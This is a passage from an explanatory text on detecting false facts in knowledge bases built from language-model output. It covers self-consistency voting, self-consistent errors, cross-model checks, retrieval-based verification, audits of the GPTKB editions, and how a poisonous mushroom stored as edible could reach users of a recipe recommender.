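In the experiment with invented facts, Davidson and colleagues limited the bias by asking about every answer twice, once whether it was correct and once whether it was incorrect. If the output is yes both times, the verdict is unusable. KGFiller could do the same by prompting the model once on whether the fly agaric is edible and once on whether it is poisonous.

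Asking a model both to answer a question and to judge a proposed answer helps less when the fact has changed. An outdated answer is on-topic but false, and a self-check is unusually likely to pass it. The researchers taught models an invented fact, then trained them on a replacement. The models gave the new answer to an open question but accepted both the old and new answers when asked to judge them. The training text never marked the old answer as no longer true, and text about real updates seldom does either. Similarly, on the weekly US song charts, GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 models were worse at rejecting a song that had held the same position a week earlier or later than at rejecting a random song from the top ten.

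### Certain, wrong, and able to answer correctly

Researchers have since studied contradictions like Gemma's on thousands of questions, where a model answers one wording correctly and another wrongly. In *HACK*, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) first established what each model knew. They asked three open models with 7 to 9 billion weights trivia questions and collected six answers to each question, one by always taking the most probable word and five by random sampling. They counted a question as known only if all six answers matched the reference exactly. About two thirds of the questions in one collection passed this test, and about one third in a harder collection.

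They then put different text in front of the known questions. Some versions demanded accuracy, some imitated a hesitant user, some gave ordinary instructions, and one told a story, with spelling mistakes, about two students who only need a pass. The models now answered between 3 and 14 per cent of the known questions wrongly, depending on the model, the questions and the wording. For example, Llama 3.1 8B had named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but it named the Arctic fox when told to be "truthful and meticulously accurate".

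Besides being worded differently, the later prompts showed each model only one worked example, while the test of knowledge showed three. This difference may account for some of the errors. The label "known" still has independent support. The researchers used a technique called steering, which shifts a model's internal vectors in the direction that separates correct from false answers. Steering adds no facts, so it should work mainly where the model already stores the fact. It corrected 13 to 21 per cent of the errors on known questions, but only 5 to 7 per cent of the errors on questions the models had never answered correctly.

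Simhi and colleagues measured certainty in three ways: the probability of the answer's first token, its lead over the next most probable token, and how much the meaning varied across repeated answers. They set the threshold between "certain" and "uncertain" where it best separated right answers from wrong ones. Between 9 and 43 per cent of the errors on known questions counted as certain. Multiplying the upper ends of the two ranges gives about 6 per cent of the known questions, so these errors are uncommon, but no certainty threshold will remove them without also removing many correct answers.

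Asking the model to reflect on its answer, the remedy closest to a self-check, was among the methods that caught the fewest of these high-certainty errors. Declining to answer when certainty was low did somewhat better, though much worse than its overall accuracy would suggest. Small classifiers trained on the model's internal vectors did best, and they did almost as well on these errors as on others. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper from the same group, compared three ways of measuring certainty and found that repeated sampling missed the most errors.

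### Asking again and keeping what persists

Ciatto and colleagues considered repeated sampling for KGFiller but objected to the number of queries. Five runs with GPT-3.5 Turbo, however, would have required about 6,200 queries, cost about 30 cents and taken less than 80 minutes, so the number of queries was a weak reason to reject repeated sampling for that model. A more serious problem is that the method tacitly assumes false answers vary between runs while true ones recur.

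Suppose the program sends a query five times and keeps a name that appears in at least three of the replies. If the name has probability p of appearing in any one reply, it survives with probability

S(p) = 10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵.

| Chance of appearing in one reply | Chance of surviving the vote |
|---|---|
| 20% | 5.8% |
| 50% | 50.0% |
| 80% | 94.2% |
| 95% | 99.9% |

The vote removes nearly all false names that appear in 20% of samples, but almost none that appear in 95%. If a knowledge base started with 100 false names of each kind, about 6 of the less frequent names and 100 of the more frequent ones would remain. Anyone who audited the result by sampling the model again would see most of these errors repeated, and could mistake that consistency for accuracy.

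The formula does not take into account whether a name is correct. A rare but edible mushroom that the model names in one reply out of five has the same 5.8 per cent chance of surviving the vote as a false name that appears equally often. The vote keeps what the model says often, so it favours porcini over less famous edible species, and would also keep a famous poisonous one.

The temperature setting matters too. At temperature T, the software raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales, so if one continuation is twice as probable as its only rival at temperature 1, the ratio at temperature T is

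2^(1/T) to 1.

At KGFiller's temperature setting of 0.1 for Gemma, the ratio is 1,024 to 1. Five replies would then be nearly identical, so voting among them would be almost no test of the answer. At 0.5 the ratio is 4 to 1, so an uncertain answer can vary between replies.

Changing the wording between queries is probably a better test than repeating the same query. In the *HACK* experiments, two styles of prompt each led the same model into errors on known questions, but the two sets of errors overlapped by only 29 to 47 per cent (shared errors divided by all errors in either set). Many errors therefore depend on the wording. But high-certainty errors were more stable across wordings than random samples of the other errors, so changing the wording would miss more of them. The four variants of KGFiller's question probably differ too little to help much.

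### Errors that never vary

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, studied errors for which the premise fails completely. They took a model's most probable answer to a question and drew 15 more at temperature 0.5. A second program compared the meanings, treating two answers as the same if each implied the other. The researchers called a false first answer a *self-consistent error* if all 15 samples agreed with it, and an inconsistent error if any differed.

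Researchers counted inconsistent and self-consistent errors in nine Qwen and Llama models, ranging from 1 billion to 72 billion weights, using science questions from SciQ and general trivia from TriviaQA. Inconsistent errors became much rarer as the models grew, while the number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly. Larger models therefore make fewer errors overall, but a greater share of their errors cannot be detected by asking again.

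Tan and colleagues then tested four sorts of detector. One used the average probability of the answer's tokens, and another asked the model whether its own answer was true and took the probability of "true" as the score. A probe, a small classifier, read the model's internal vectors. The remaining method was *semantic entropy*, which samples several answers, groups them by meaning and measures how widely they spread over the groups:

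H = −Σ p(c) log p(c),

where p(c) is the share of the probability that falls in group c. If all the answers mean the same, H is 0. If they split evenly between two meanings, H is log 2, or about 0.69. A high value is supposed to warn of an error.

The table gives the AUROC for Llama 3.1 8B. Each test set contained errors of only one kind, together with correct answers.

| Detector | SciQ, inconsistent errors | SciQ, self-consistent errors | TriviaQA, inconsistent errors | TriviaQA, self-consistent errors |
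|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the answer | 0.82 | 0.63 | 0.85 | 0.62 |
| Model judges its own answer | 0.76 | 0.63 | 0.80 | 0.68 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.88 | 0.46 | 0.92 | 0.52 |
| Probe of the model's vectors | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.79 |
| The same probe, plus one of a second model | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.95 | 0.85 |

Semantic entropy detects these errors poorly almost by definition, because it measures only variation between answers, and the researchers selected errors where the answers did not vary. Its detection score can even fall below 0.5, because some correct answers vary a little and so have higher entropy than the errors.

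The second row is more informative because the definition of a self-consistent error doesn't require the model to endorse the answer it repeats. Across all four models and both question sets, asking the model about its own answer scored 0.67 to 0.85 for inconsistent errors, but only 0.53 to 0.75 for self-consistent ones. So a model that gives the same false answer every time often endorses it too, though not always.

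Tan and colleagues suggest common misconceptions in the training text as a possible cause of self-consistent errors. Strong learned associations may also cause them, since models tend to repeat answers based on such associations, and detectors often miss the false ones, called associated hallucinations. Nobody seems to have checked how much the two kinds of error overlap.

### Asking a second model

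The last row of the table shows the gain from a second model. It does not answer the question or vote. It reads the question together with the first model's answer, and a separate probe turns its internal vectors into a suspicion score. The final score is a weighted average,

score = (1 − λ) × (first model's probe) + λ × (second model's probe),

with λ chosen on held-out data. For answers from Qwen2.5 7B on SciQ, the first model's probe alone reached 0.825 on self-consistent errors. Adding a Llama model with 3 billion weights raised this to 0.845, and one with 70 billion raised it to 0.879. With Qwen2.5 72B as the second model, the best λ was 1, which means ignoring the first model's signals altogether. The method needs access to the weights of any model whose vectors it reads, and a supply of answers already marked right or wrong to train the probes.

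A second model helps because it tends to make different mistakes. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6 per cent of the questions on which Qwen2.5 14B made self-consistent errors. In the *HACK* experiments, two models' errors on questions they both knew overlapped by only 9 to 16 per cent, far less than one model's errors overlapped under two styles of prompt.

Studies of newer and more numerous models are less encouraging. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared hundreds of models on multiple-choice tests and found that two models often choose the same option when both are wrong. Agreement was higher between models from the same developer and between more accurate models. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time. A majority vote of 15 models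 was right on 84.3 per cent of the questions, fewer than the best single model (90.5 per cent), although at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4 per cent.

The figures of 9.6 and 87 per cent are compatible because they are shares of different things. The first is a share of all the questions on which one model was consistently wrong, including those the other model got right. The second covers only models that were wrong. For example, model A might get 100 questions wrong, while model B gets 80 of them right and repeats A's mistake on 17 of the other 20. The two would then agree in 85 per cent of their joint failures, but comparing their answers would still expose 83 of A's 100 errors. Multiple-choice questions also inflate agreement because they offer only a few wrong options, whereas an open question about a birthplace has thousands. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated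 Failure Across Language Models* (2026) uses a measure closer to what a checker needs. It draws five answers from each model and counts identical wrong answers as a share of all pairings in which at least one model is wrong.

Davidson and colleagues compared how GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash judged statements they were given. Both models accepted the same false share-index value in 3.0 per cent of cases, 3.3 times the rate expected if their errors were independent. For basketball scores, the rate was 17.2 per cent, 2.3 times the expected rate. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) also reports correlated errors in forecasting, with an average correlation of 0.77 between GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, though a surprising event makes every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction.

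None of this work repeats the test of self-consistent errors with newer models, but it suggests that 9.6 per cent is optimistic for two strong current models trained on much the same web data. Asking a second model from another developer is still a better check than asking the first one again, but its approval is weaker evidence than an independent judge's.

### What self-checking removes

It makes more sense to send entries that fail such a check to a person, or compare them with a reliable source, than to delete them automatically. In the category experiment, Gemma-2-9B gave the right verdict on 87 per cent of the completions. If it were equally reliable on true and false entries, and a knowledge base held 90 true entries and 10 false ones, it would flag about 9 of the false entries and about 12 of the true ones. Deleting everything it flagged would therefore remove more true entries than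 false ones. With GPT 5.4's rates on obscure facts, the check would flag about 6 false entries and 16 true ones.

The two forms of self-check catch different errors. Asking the same question again works best on arbitrary guesses, like the three birth years for an obscure botanist, because the guesses differ. A yes-or-no question works poorly on such guesses, since a model with no information about the botanist can only guess whether 1871 is right, and may lean towards yes.

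The yes-or-no question works best on errors like the fly agaric, where the model has learned the relevant fact but the original request did not elicit it. Repeating that request could easily have produced the same mushroom each time, particularly at a temperature of 0.1.

Asking a model the same question repeatedly and asking it to confirm its answer both tend to miss an error that the model has learned as a fact. A model that has learned the popular story that Edison invented the light bulb will keep naming him, and it will probably say yes when asked to confirm the answer. A second model will often have learned the same story from the same web pages.

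## What outside evidence catches and what audits have found

A truth check tests an entry against outside evidence, such as a field guide or an election record, without relying on what any model has learned. It can catch on-topic false outputs that pass every check of form and type. The number it catches depends on whether it finds the right evidence, and the usefulness of its warnings depends on how rare the errors are.

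### From a triple to a verdict

A truth check finds sources on an entry, compares the entry with them and gives it a label. Shami, Marchesin and Silvello (2026), in *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Knowledge Graph Validation*, built one and ran it on 13,530 triples. It works as follows:

1. A language model rewrites the triple as an ordinary sentence. A search for a raw label such as "isMarriedTo" tends to lead straight back to the database that the triple came from.
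2. The model writes up to ten questions about the sentence, and the program keeps the three closest to it in meaning.
3. The program sends the sentence and the questions to Google and downloads up to 100 pages for each.
4. It discards pages from the knowledge base's own sources. DBpedia, for example, takes its facts from Wikipedia, so a Wikipedia page would only confirm that the copying had worked.
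5. It picks the ten most relevant documents, cuts them into short overlapping passages and gives these to a model, which answers "true" or "false".

True and false are often too few labels, because sources may not settle whether a claim is true. Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski (2026) use four labels in *Constructing Disambiguated Knowledge Bases from Large Language Models at Scale*. A triple is true if web sources directly support it, plausible if it agrees with them but none states it, implausible if it does not agree with them, and false if they contradict it. They label "*The Theory of Wages*, main subject, unemployment" false, because the book is about wages. They label "Victoria Street railway station, distance from, Maitland railway station" implausible, because a distance should be a number. A type check could have caught the station triple, but the book triple is an on-topic false output,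 and catching it takes some knowledge of what the book says. *GraphMERT* (2025) separates these two problems by giving medical triples one score for support in a source text and another for fit with the ontology.

Sources can also disagree. *Beyond Questions* (2026) instructs its model judge to answer that the passages do not determine a triple's truth if they both support and contradict it. This could easily happen with the fly agaric, since a search for it as an edible mushroom may return both field guides that list it as poisonous and Rubel and Arora's case for boiling it. The check would then neither confirm nor reject the entry, unless the entry stated how the cook prepares the mushroom.

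Hu, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Enabling LLM Knowledge Analysis via Extensive Materialization*, think language models can largely do the task of comparing a triple with a relevant text. Finding the text is harder. *Bridging Structure and Semantics* describes a search of Wikipedia for sentences that express triples from Freebase, which found none for many of the triples. The paper attributes this to the limits of the search and doesn't take it as proof that the evidence is missing. Its program also has a model write a sentence for each triple. This helps with classification, but the paper warns that these sentences are not independent evidence.

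A program can instead look for the fact in an existing knowledge base. *Validating ChatGPT Facts through RDF Knowledge Graphs and Sentence Similarity* (2023) describes a program that compares ChatGPT's statements with DBpedia or with a collection of 400 knowledge graphs. It was tested on 2,000 statements about famous Greek people, places and events, about 27 per cent of which were wrong. Each comparison takes a few seconds. But the program can only confirm facts that are already stored, and a new knowledge base limited to those facts would add little.

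### Verdicts with and without documents

Shami and colleagues used three collections of triples. FactBench has 2,800, of which 54 per cent are true. Its makers produced the false ones by altering true triples while keeping every entry the right type, so the false ones are also on-topic. The other two collections are samples from real knowledge bases, in which people had marked the errors. The DBpedia sample has 9,344 triples, of which 85 per cent are true, and the YAGO sample has 1,386, of which 99 per cent are true.

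Four open models with 7 to 9 billion weights, along with GPT-4o mini, judged each triple. They first relied only on what they had learned, under three styles of prompt, and then used the retrieved passages. The study scores the two labels separately. For the label "false", let P be the share of triples with that label that really are false, and R the share of all false triples that receive it. The score is

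F1 = 2PR / (P + R),

which is high only if both are high. The table gives the range over the models and prompts. The last column shows what tossing a coin would score.

| Collection | F1 for "false", no documents | F1 for "false", with documents | Coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| FactBench (46% false) | 0.70–0.76 | 0.80–0.90 | 0.48 |
| DBpedia (15% false) | 0.20–0.37 | 0.33–0.39 | 0.23 |
| YAGO (1% false) | 0.01–0.03 | 0.02–0.03 | 0.02 |

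Documents clearly help on FactBench. They help much less on DBpedia, where Gemma2's score for true triples fell from 0.85 to 0.79. Shami and colleagues suspect this is because DBpedia's data is more varied. Its sample has 1,092 relations, while FactBench has only 10, and a search that works for birthplaces may not work for railway gauges.

The YAGO scores look like a complete failure partly because of the measure used. The sample contains only about 14 false triples. A checker that caught all of them and wrongly flagged just 5 per cent of the true ones would still score only 0.29, because it would raise about 69 false alarms along with the 14 correct warnings.

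A bias towards accepting triples, the explanation Shami and colleagues give, can't fully account for the low scores. With a direct question and no documents, Qwen2.5 scored 0.42 for the label "true" on YAGO. Since nearly all the triples are true, this means it accepted only about 27 per cent of the true ones and rejected far too many.

The most common mistakes on FactBench and DBpedia concerned places and nationalities, which account for 1,729 of Gemma2's 2,960 errors on DBpedia. In another 353, the passages lacked the relevant detail. These categories are only a rough guide, because they come from the models' own explanations of their errors. Some correct answers may also have been marked wrong, because a triple counts as true if the stored version of the knowledge base supports it, and the DBpedia sample dates from 2015. A checker that reads a current web page about, say, a company's chief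 executive could be marked wrong because its information is newer.

Letting the four open models vote did not reliably beat the best single model. Split votes became rarer when all four read the same passages, falling from between 17 and 24 per cent to 9 per cent on DBpedia. This greater agreement may not mean better accuracy, because a misleading page can lead all four models to the same wrong answer.

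Other work also supports using retrieval. In *ClaimPKG* (2025), which tests written claims against a knowledge graph, the best model without retrieved evidence averaged 69 per cent, well below the methods that used it. Ma and colleagues' program, which plans its own searches, also did well, though half the items in its test sets were false. All these models have stronger successors, which probably read passages better but would still face the problem of rare errors.

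Retrieval is also slow. The open models judged a triple in 0.2 to 0.4 seconds when asked directly and in about 2 seconds when given passages, but collecting the web pages took about six minutes per triple. At that rate, one machine working through 10,000 triples in sequence would need about six weeks.

### Screening 10,000 entries

Suppose a knowledge base has 10,000 entries, of which 200 are false. A checker catches 70 per cent of the false entries and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the true ones. (These numbers are invented.) It then flags

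0.70 × 200 = 140 false entries and 0.05 × 9,800 = 490 true ones.

Only 140 of the 630 warnings, or 22 per cent, are correct. Deleting every flagged entry would cut the share of false entries from 2 per cent to 0.64 per cent (60 of the remaining 9,370), but it would also delete 490 true ones.

The same checker looks much better on a worse knowledge base.

| False entries at the start | False entries flagged | True entries flagged | Share of warnings that are correct | False entries left |
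|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 70 | 495 | 12% | 30 |
| 200 | 140 | 490 | 22% | 60 |
| 2,000 | 1,400 | 400 | 78% | 600 |

A checker's accuracy on a test set where half the statements are false is therefore a poor guide to its performance on a knowledge base that is mostly right.

As with self-checks, people should review the flagged entries before anyone deletes them. At three minutes each, reviewing the 630 flagged entries takes about 32 hours, compared with 500 hours for all 10,000. If the reviewers wrongly accept one false entry in five, 28 of the 140 false entries flagged are kept, and 88 false entries remain in total.

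Many of the 60 entries that the checker missed are probably ones for which it found no good source, or for which the sources repeat the mistake, so running the same check again would catch few of them.

### Auditing a hundred million triples

GPTKB is a series of knowledge bases that researchers built entirely from language models' answers. A program asks a model for triples about one subject, the American engineer Vannevar Bush. It then asks about every named thing in the answers, and repeats this with each new set of answers. The choice of Bush hardly matters, because a few steps from almost any well-known subject lead to the same places and people.

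Hu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *GPTKB v1.5*, describe an edition built from GPT-4.1. It contains 100 million triples about 6.1 million subjects, and the queries cost about $14,000. They drew 1,000 triples at random and used a model to check them against web search results. The model classified 75.5 per cent as true, 5.0 per cent as plausible and 19.5 per cent as false. People who checked 100 triples by hand found 75 per cent true and 14 per cent false. They could not decide on the rest, mostly because some part of the triple made no sense.

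Ghosh, Giordano and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing a KB Elicitation of Frontier LLM Knowledge*, checked random triples by hand until they had 50 that they could not verify as correct. In 32 of these, the object was wrong but usually related to the right answer. One triple gives William McKinley as the current representative of Ohio's 7th congressional district. McKinley represented Ohio's 17th district in Congress and died in 1901. A type check would pass the entry because he was a politician and the relation requires one.

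Of the other 18, half had obscure, ambiguous or non-existent subjects, and half had dubious relations, probably because the program had merged relations that only sounded alike. Because the sample was only 50, the true share of wrong objects could be anywhere from about 50 to 76 per cent. Still, on-topic errors appear to be the most common kind in this knowledge base.

Among the subject areas in the audit, locations had the lowest share of false triples, at 17.5 per cent, and politics had the highest, at 27.3 per cent. The other 72.7 per cent of political triples were true, and none were rated merely plausible. Ghosh and colleagues suggest that the model mirrors the polarisation of political debate. A simpler explanation is a very small sample, because 8 true triples and 3 false ones would give these percentages. If 6 per cent of political triples were merely plausible, as in other areas,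 a sample of 11 would contain none of them about half the time.

### A better edition, or a kinder judge

GPTKB 2.0 appeared in August 2026, with 38.4 million triples that GPT-5.1 generated about 1.6 million subjects. Its new program also gives each subject a short description, to distinguish, for example, the city of Munich from the film of that name. The table compares the audit results in per cent.

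| Edition | Judge | True | Plausible | Implausible | False |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First (GPT-4o mini, 2024) | Model, 1,000 triples | 31 | 61 | 1 | 7 |
| v1.5 | Model, 1,000 triples | 75.5 | 5.0 | not used | 19.5 |
| v1.5 | People, 100 triples | 75 | 11 undecided | not used | 14 |
| 2.0 | People, 200 triples | 94.5 | 2.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| 2.0 | Model, 1,000 triples | 92.8 | 5.5 | 1.2 | 0.5 |

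The share of triples that the model judges labelled false rose from 7 to 19.5 per cent and then fell to 0.5 per cent. These figures don't show how the models' accuracy changed over time. In the first edition, the judge labelled most triples plausible because the five search snippets it saw didn't settle whether they were true.

The judges changed again between v1.5 and 2.0. For v1.5, a program ran a fixed search for each triple and passed the snippets to the model. For 2.0, the judge could write its own search queries and was also given the subject's description. Hu and colleagues compared three judges to test how much the choice matters. Llama 4 Scout, with fixed queries, labelled 19.9 per cent of the triples false. Opus 4.7 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which wrote their own queries, labelled 1.7 and 1.4 per cent false. All three labelled roughly the same share true (76 to 84 per cent), so their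 verdicts differed mainly on whether an unconfirmed triple is plausible or false. With a fixed-query judge, the share of false triples was about 20 per cent in both tests and did not fall sharply between them.

The descriptions also affect the judge's verdicts. *GPTKB 2.0* (Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski, 2026) reports that when the judge did not see them, the share of triples judged true fell from 92.8 to 80.0 per cent and the share judged false rose from 0.5 to 7.7 per cent. One possible reason is that nobody can check a fact about "John Martin" without knowing which John Martin it concerns. But a language model also wrote the descriptions, and Hu and colleagues acknowledge that the descriptions could bias the judge. The published figures don't separate the two effects.

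The human audits are better evidence of progress. They found 14 false triples in 100 for v1.5 and 4 in 200 for GPTKB 2.0, a difference too large for chance to explain easily, though the descriptions probably account for some of it. In an earlier trial, the researchers checked 200 GPT-5.1 triples by hand without descriptions and found 83.5 per cent true, compared with 75 per cent for v1.5 and 94.5 per cent in the final audit. GPTKB 2.0 is probably more accurate than v1.5, but it is unclear by how much. Giving the same judges a shuffled mixture of triples from both editions, with the same information about each subject, would measure the difference.

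YAGO and DBpedia were rated 99 and 85 per cent correct, so GPTKB 2.0 seems to be in the range of older knowledge bases that rest on human work. Software assembled both, largely from what volunteers had written for Wikipedia. The figures can't be used to rank the three. The YAGO sample covers only 16 kinds of relation, while GPTKB 2.0 has more than 200,000, including odd ones such as "distance to Dresden". The DBpedia figure comes from a version more than ten years old, and at least three people labelled each triple, whereas one of GPTKB's own authors labelled the 200 GPTKB triples.

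### What a sample of 200 can show

Four false triples in a sample of 200 make 2 per cent, but another sample would probably have contained a different number. A standard way to express this uncertainty is the Wilson interval. With an observed share p, a sample of size n and z = 1.96 for 95 per cent confidence, its limits are

[p + z²/2n ± z √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n).

If 2 per cent of a sample of 200 triples are false, the confidence interval for the error rate runs from about 0.8 to 5.0 per cent. That would mean between 0.3 and 1.9 million false triples in a set of 38.4 million.

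The model's verdicts on 1,000 triples give a narrower interval, from 0.2 to 1.2 per cent, but only because the sample is larger. The formula does not account for wrong labels, so adding more labels from an unreliable judge narrows the interval without correcting the judge's errors. Marchesin, Ceccarello and Silvello (2026), in *LLMs as Stratification Signals for KG Accuracy Evaluation*, found that estimates of a knowledge base's accuracy taken directly from language models could be off by as much as 45 per cent.

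Rare errors are a separate problem. Suppose one entry in 10,000 names a poisonous species as food. The chance that a random sample of 200 contains at least one such entry is

1 − (1 − 1/10,000)²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.02,

or 2 per cent. A knowledge base the size of GPTKB 2.0 could therefore contain about 3,800 errors of this kind, and 49 audits out of 50 would not turn up a single one. For a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one, the sample would need about 30,000 entries. At three minutes each, that is 1,500 hours of work. Anyone worried about a particular danger should search for it directly, by pulling out every entry about wild mushrooms, for example, and checking those.

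Marchesin and colleagues propose a way to get more out of each hour when the aim is to estimate overall accuracy. Several models first vote on the triples. The program uses the votes to sort subjects into groups that are probably more or less accurate, and people then label a sample from each group. Suppose 90 per cent of the triples fall into a group with 1 per cent false, and the other 10 per cent into a group with half false. The number of labels needed for a given precision is proportional to the variance, which is

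0.059 × 0.941 ≈ 0.056 without groups, and
0.9 × (0.01 × 0.99) + 0.1 × (0.5 × 0.5) ≈ 0.034 with them.

Using the groups reduces the number of labels needed by about 39 per cent. On real knowledge bases, the researchers report reductions of 11 to 54 per cent. People assign all the final labels, so a poor model makes the groups less useful but does not bias the result.

### Lists of poisonous species

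The most direct way to keep the program from storing the fly agaric as an edible mushroom is to give it a list of species that nobody should eat. The program checks each name against the list before storing it and rejects any match. Such a list supplies labelled false statements, which made detection possible in the theorem of Karbasi and colleagues.

A list like this needs careful upkeep. The same mushroom goes by "*Amanita muscaria*", "fly agaric" and the older scientific name "*Agaricus muscarius*", so a program that compares spellings will miss it unless the list includes every name. A species can also be absent because it is harmless or because nobody has tested it, and the program has no way to distinguish the two cases. The list and the ontology must also use the same definition of "edible".

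A positive list, which admits only species recorded as edible in a trusted source, is safer because a gap in it excludes an edible mushroom instead of admitting a poisonous one. But the program could then import the names from that source instead of asking a language model for them. When mistakes can kill, importing is probably the better choice.

Neither kind of list helps with ordinary facts. People can catalogue dangerous mushrooms because the number of species is limited and whether a species is dangerous rarely changes. Nobody could list every congressional district that McKinley did not represent, or everything that does not go into carbonara.

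### How well people check

Ciatto and colleagues expect experts to review what KGFiller produces. That is reasonable for a food ontology with a few hundred instances, but not for GPTKB 2.0, which would take one person about 1,100 working years to review at three minutes per triple.

Reviewers also make mistakes, and they are most likely to accept a false entry when it sounds right. The problem is worse when false entries are rare. If 98 per cent of entries are true, a reviewer who approves everything without reading it is right 98 per cent of the time.

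The audit of GPTKB 2.0 gives limited evidence of how reliable its human labels are. A second author labelled 100 of the 200 triples and agreed with the first on 90. The first author had labelled 94.5 per cent of the triples true and the second 90 per cent, and two people labelling at random in those proportions would agree on about 85. The agreement therefore shows little about whether the two would pick out the same errors.

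None of the GPTKB audits measured how often a reviewer accepts a false triple. Organisers could measure this by planting plausible false entries among the ordinary ones. Suppose a reviewer approves 15 of 50 planted errors, a miss rate of 30 per cent. If the same reviewer finds 4 errors among 200 ordinary entries, the better estimate is 4/0.7, or nearly 6, because the reviewer catches only 70 per cent of errors. The correction works only if the planted errors are about as hard to spot as the real ones, so they should come from a model's actual mistakes. Asking reviewers to name the source that convinced them would probably also help, because they couldn't approve an entry just because a name looked familiar.

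### Sources and conditions

Reviewing goes faster when each entry comes with its evidence. *FactNet* (2026) links Wikidata statements to the exact passages in Wikipedia and related sites that bear on them, in 316 languages, though a person or program still has to judge whether those passages support the statements. GPTKB 2.0 has no such references. For each triple, its website shows the chain of questions that led to it and the other subjects the program considered. This helps explain why the program kept two Munichs as separate entries, but it gives no reason to believe what either entry states.

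Some entries are false only because they leave something out. Wikidata lets editors attach qualifiers to a statement, such as a start and end date. The entry on McKinley would be true if it included the right district and the years of his term. A qualifier could also record how to prepare the fly agaric. GPTKB's plain triples can't include qualifiers, which may be why GPT-5.1 invented relations like "distance to Dresden" that put a third piece of information in the relation's name.

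Qualifiers only work if the programs that use the knowledge base read them. A diet-coaching program that looks up "edible" and ignores the condition would recommend the fly agaric, as Gemma did.

### Leaving the field empty

The GPTKB prompts include an instruction to return an empty list for any subject the model does not know. In the first edition, GPT-4o mini returned nothing for about half of the 5.8 million subjects. But the GPTKB 2.0 prompt also includes guidance to expect 5 or 10 facts for a little-known subject and 25 to 50 or more for a famous one, which could encourage the model to keep generating facts.

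Language models often make up an answer even when they are allowed to abstain. Ghosh and colleagues found many marriages in GPTKB v1.5 that the model had recorded for only one spouse. For 100 of these, they asked GPT-4.1 for the missing spouse's name. It gave the right name in 9 per cent of cases, left the answer empty in 13 per cent, and made something up in the rest.

Shorter answers are not necessarily better. When Hu and colleagues compared models for GPTKB 2.0, GPT-5.1 gave a median of 47 triples per subject, of which 83.5 per cent were true. The much smaller GPT-5 nano gave 8, of which 86.5 per cent were true. For a typical subject, that is about 39 true triples and 8 doubtful ones from GPT-5.1, and 7 true and 1 doubtful from GPT-5 nano. The researchers chose GPT-5.1 for its coverage. A diet coach might reasonably choose GPT-5 nano, since it needs less coverage.

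A truth check covers only what is present, so it cannot detect the harm done by empty fields. Boudourides (2026), in *Structural Hallucination in Large Language Models*, compared model-written references with a bibliographic database and found that up to 91.9 per cent of the citations were missing. Even if every reference in such a list were genuine, the list would still misrepresent the research area. A program that reads the knowledge base should therefore treat an empty field as unknown (the open-world assumption).

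## What a false entry does once it is stored

Someone who reads a false answer in a chat can see the question, the wording and any warning beside it, and can ask a follow-up question. Ciatto and colleagues asked Gemma one, and its second answer showed that the first was false. A knowledge base keeps only the claim, so the triple "*Amanita muscaria*, is a, edible mushroom" looks the same whether a mycologist entered it or a program copied it from a model's list, and the programs that read it treat it as true.

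### What gets lost on the way in

Much of the loss happens before anything reaches the knowledge base. KGFiller's prompts often ask for "names only", which leaves a model little room to add that a species needs boiling. If the model added this anyway, the parser would probably drop it.

Two 2026 tests by Quesma, a software company, show that asking models for names alone removes the warnings they would usually give. In the first, Quesma showed models photos of mushrooms and told them to return only five Latin names for each. In the second, it gave nine chat models 360 photos of 19 poisonous species and let them answer freely. The guesses were no better, and those of GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 were clearly worse, but almost every reply included a warning. Among the 3,240 replies, Quesma found one dire error without a warning, in which Gemini 3.8 Flash identified a brown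 roll-rim, a deadly species, as a shiitake.

Quesma prints eight replies to that photo as a hand-picked example. All eight identify the mushroom as an edible species, five as shiitake. All except Gemini's include a warning not to eat the mushroom based on a photo. A database that kept only the names would contain eight mistakes and no warnings, and a program that compared the replies might count the five matching names as confirmation.

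The models' replies also included requests for more evidence, such as a picture of the underside or a note on where the mushroom grew. GPT-6 Astra's replies included one every time its guess was wrong and 88 per cent of the time when it was right. For Gemini 3.8 Flash, the figures were 81 and 32 per cent. Such a request is a useful sign of uncertainty, but a triple cannot store it. Quesma concludes that developers who prevent a model from including warnings must communicate the risk themselves.

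Mushroom apps lose information in the same way. According to *Mushroom foragers warned against using AI apps for identification*, an article in the South Gippsland Sentinel-Times, an Australian local paper, the software calculates a ranked list of species with probabilities but shows the user only one name. If an app displayed "parasol, 55 per cent; deadly dapperling, 30 per cent", most people probably wouldn't eat the mushroom.

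KGFiller records where its entries came from, but outside the ontology. Ciatto and colleagues published every query and reply, along with a history that lists each change to the ontology separately. Someone who already suspects the fly agaric entry can use these records to find the reply behind it, but a program that reads only the ontology does not check them.

### The fly agaric in a recipe recommender

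The food ontology was meant for a diet coach, a recommender program that suggests recipes to suit each user's dietary needs and preferences. The coach is not part of the KGFiller paper, and nobody has reported that Gemma's mushroom ever reached a user. The following chain of events illustrates how it could.

1. KGFiller stores the fly agaric as an instance of edible mushroom.
2. The fly agaric inherits whatever holds of edible things in general, which makes it a permitted ingredient of any recipe.
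3. A user who eats no meat, dairy or gluten wants a mushroom stew but dislikes the mushroom in the recipe. The recommender looks for a substitute in the same class with a query such as `SELECT ?m WHERE { ?m a :EdibleMushroom }`, which means "find every m that is an edible mushroom".
4. The fly agaric is in the results. It passes the dietary filters, because it contains no meat, dairy or gluten.
5. The user receives a recipe for mushroom stew with *Amanita muscaria*.

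Each program in this chain works as designed. The query returns what the ontology contains, and the filters remove what they should. The user sees a recipe from a nutrition service and cannot tell that one word in it came from a language model.

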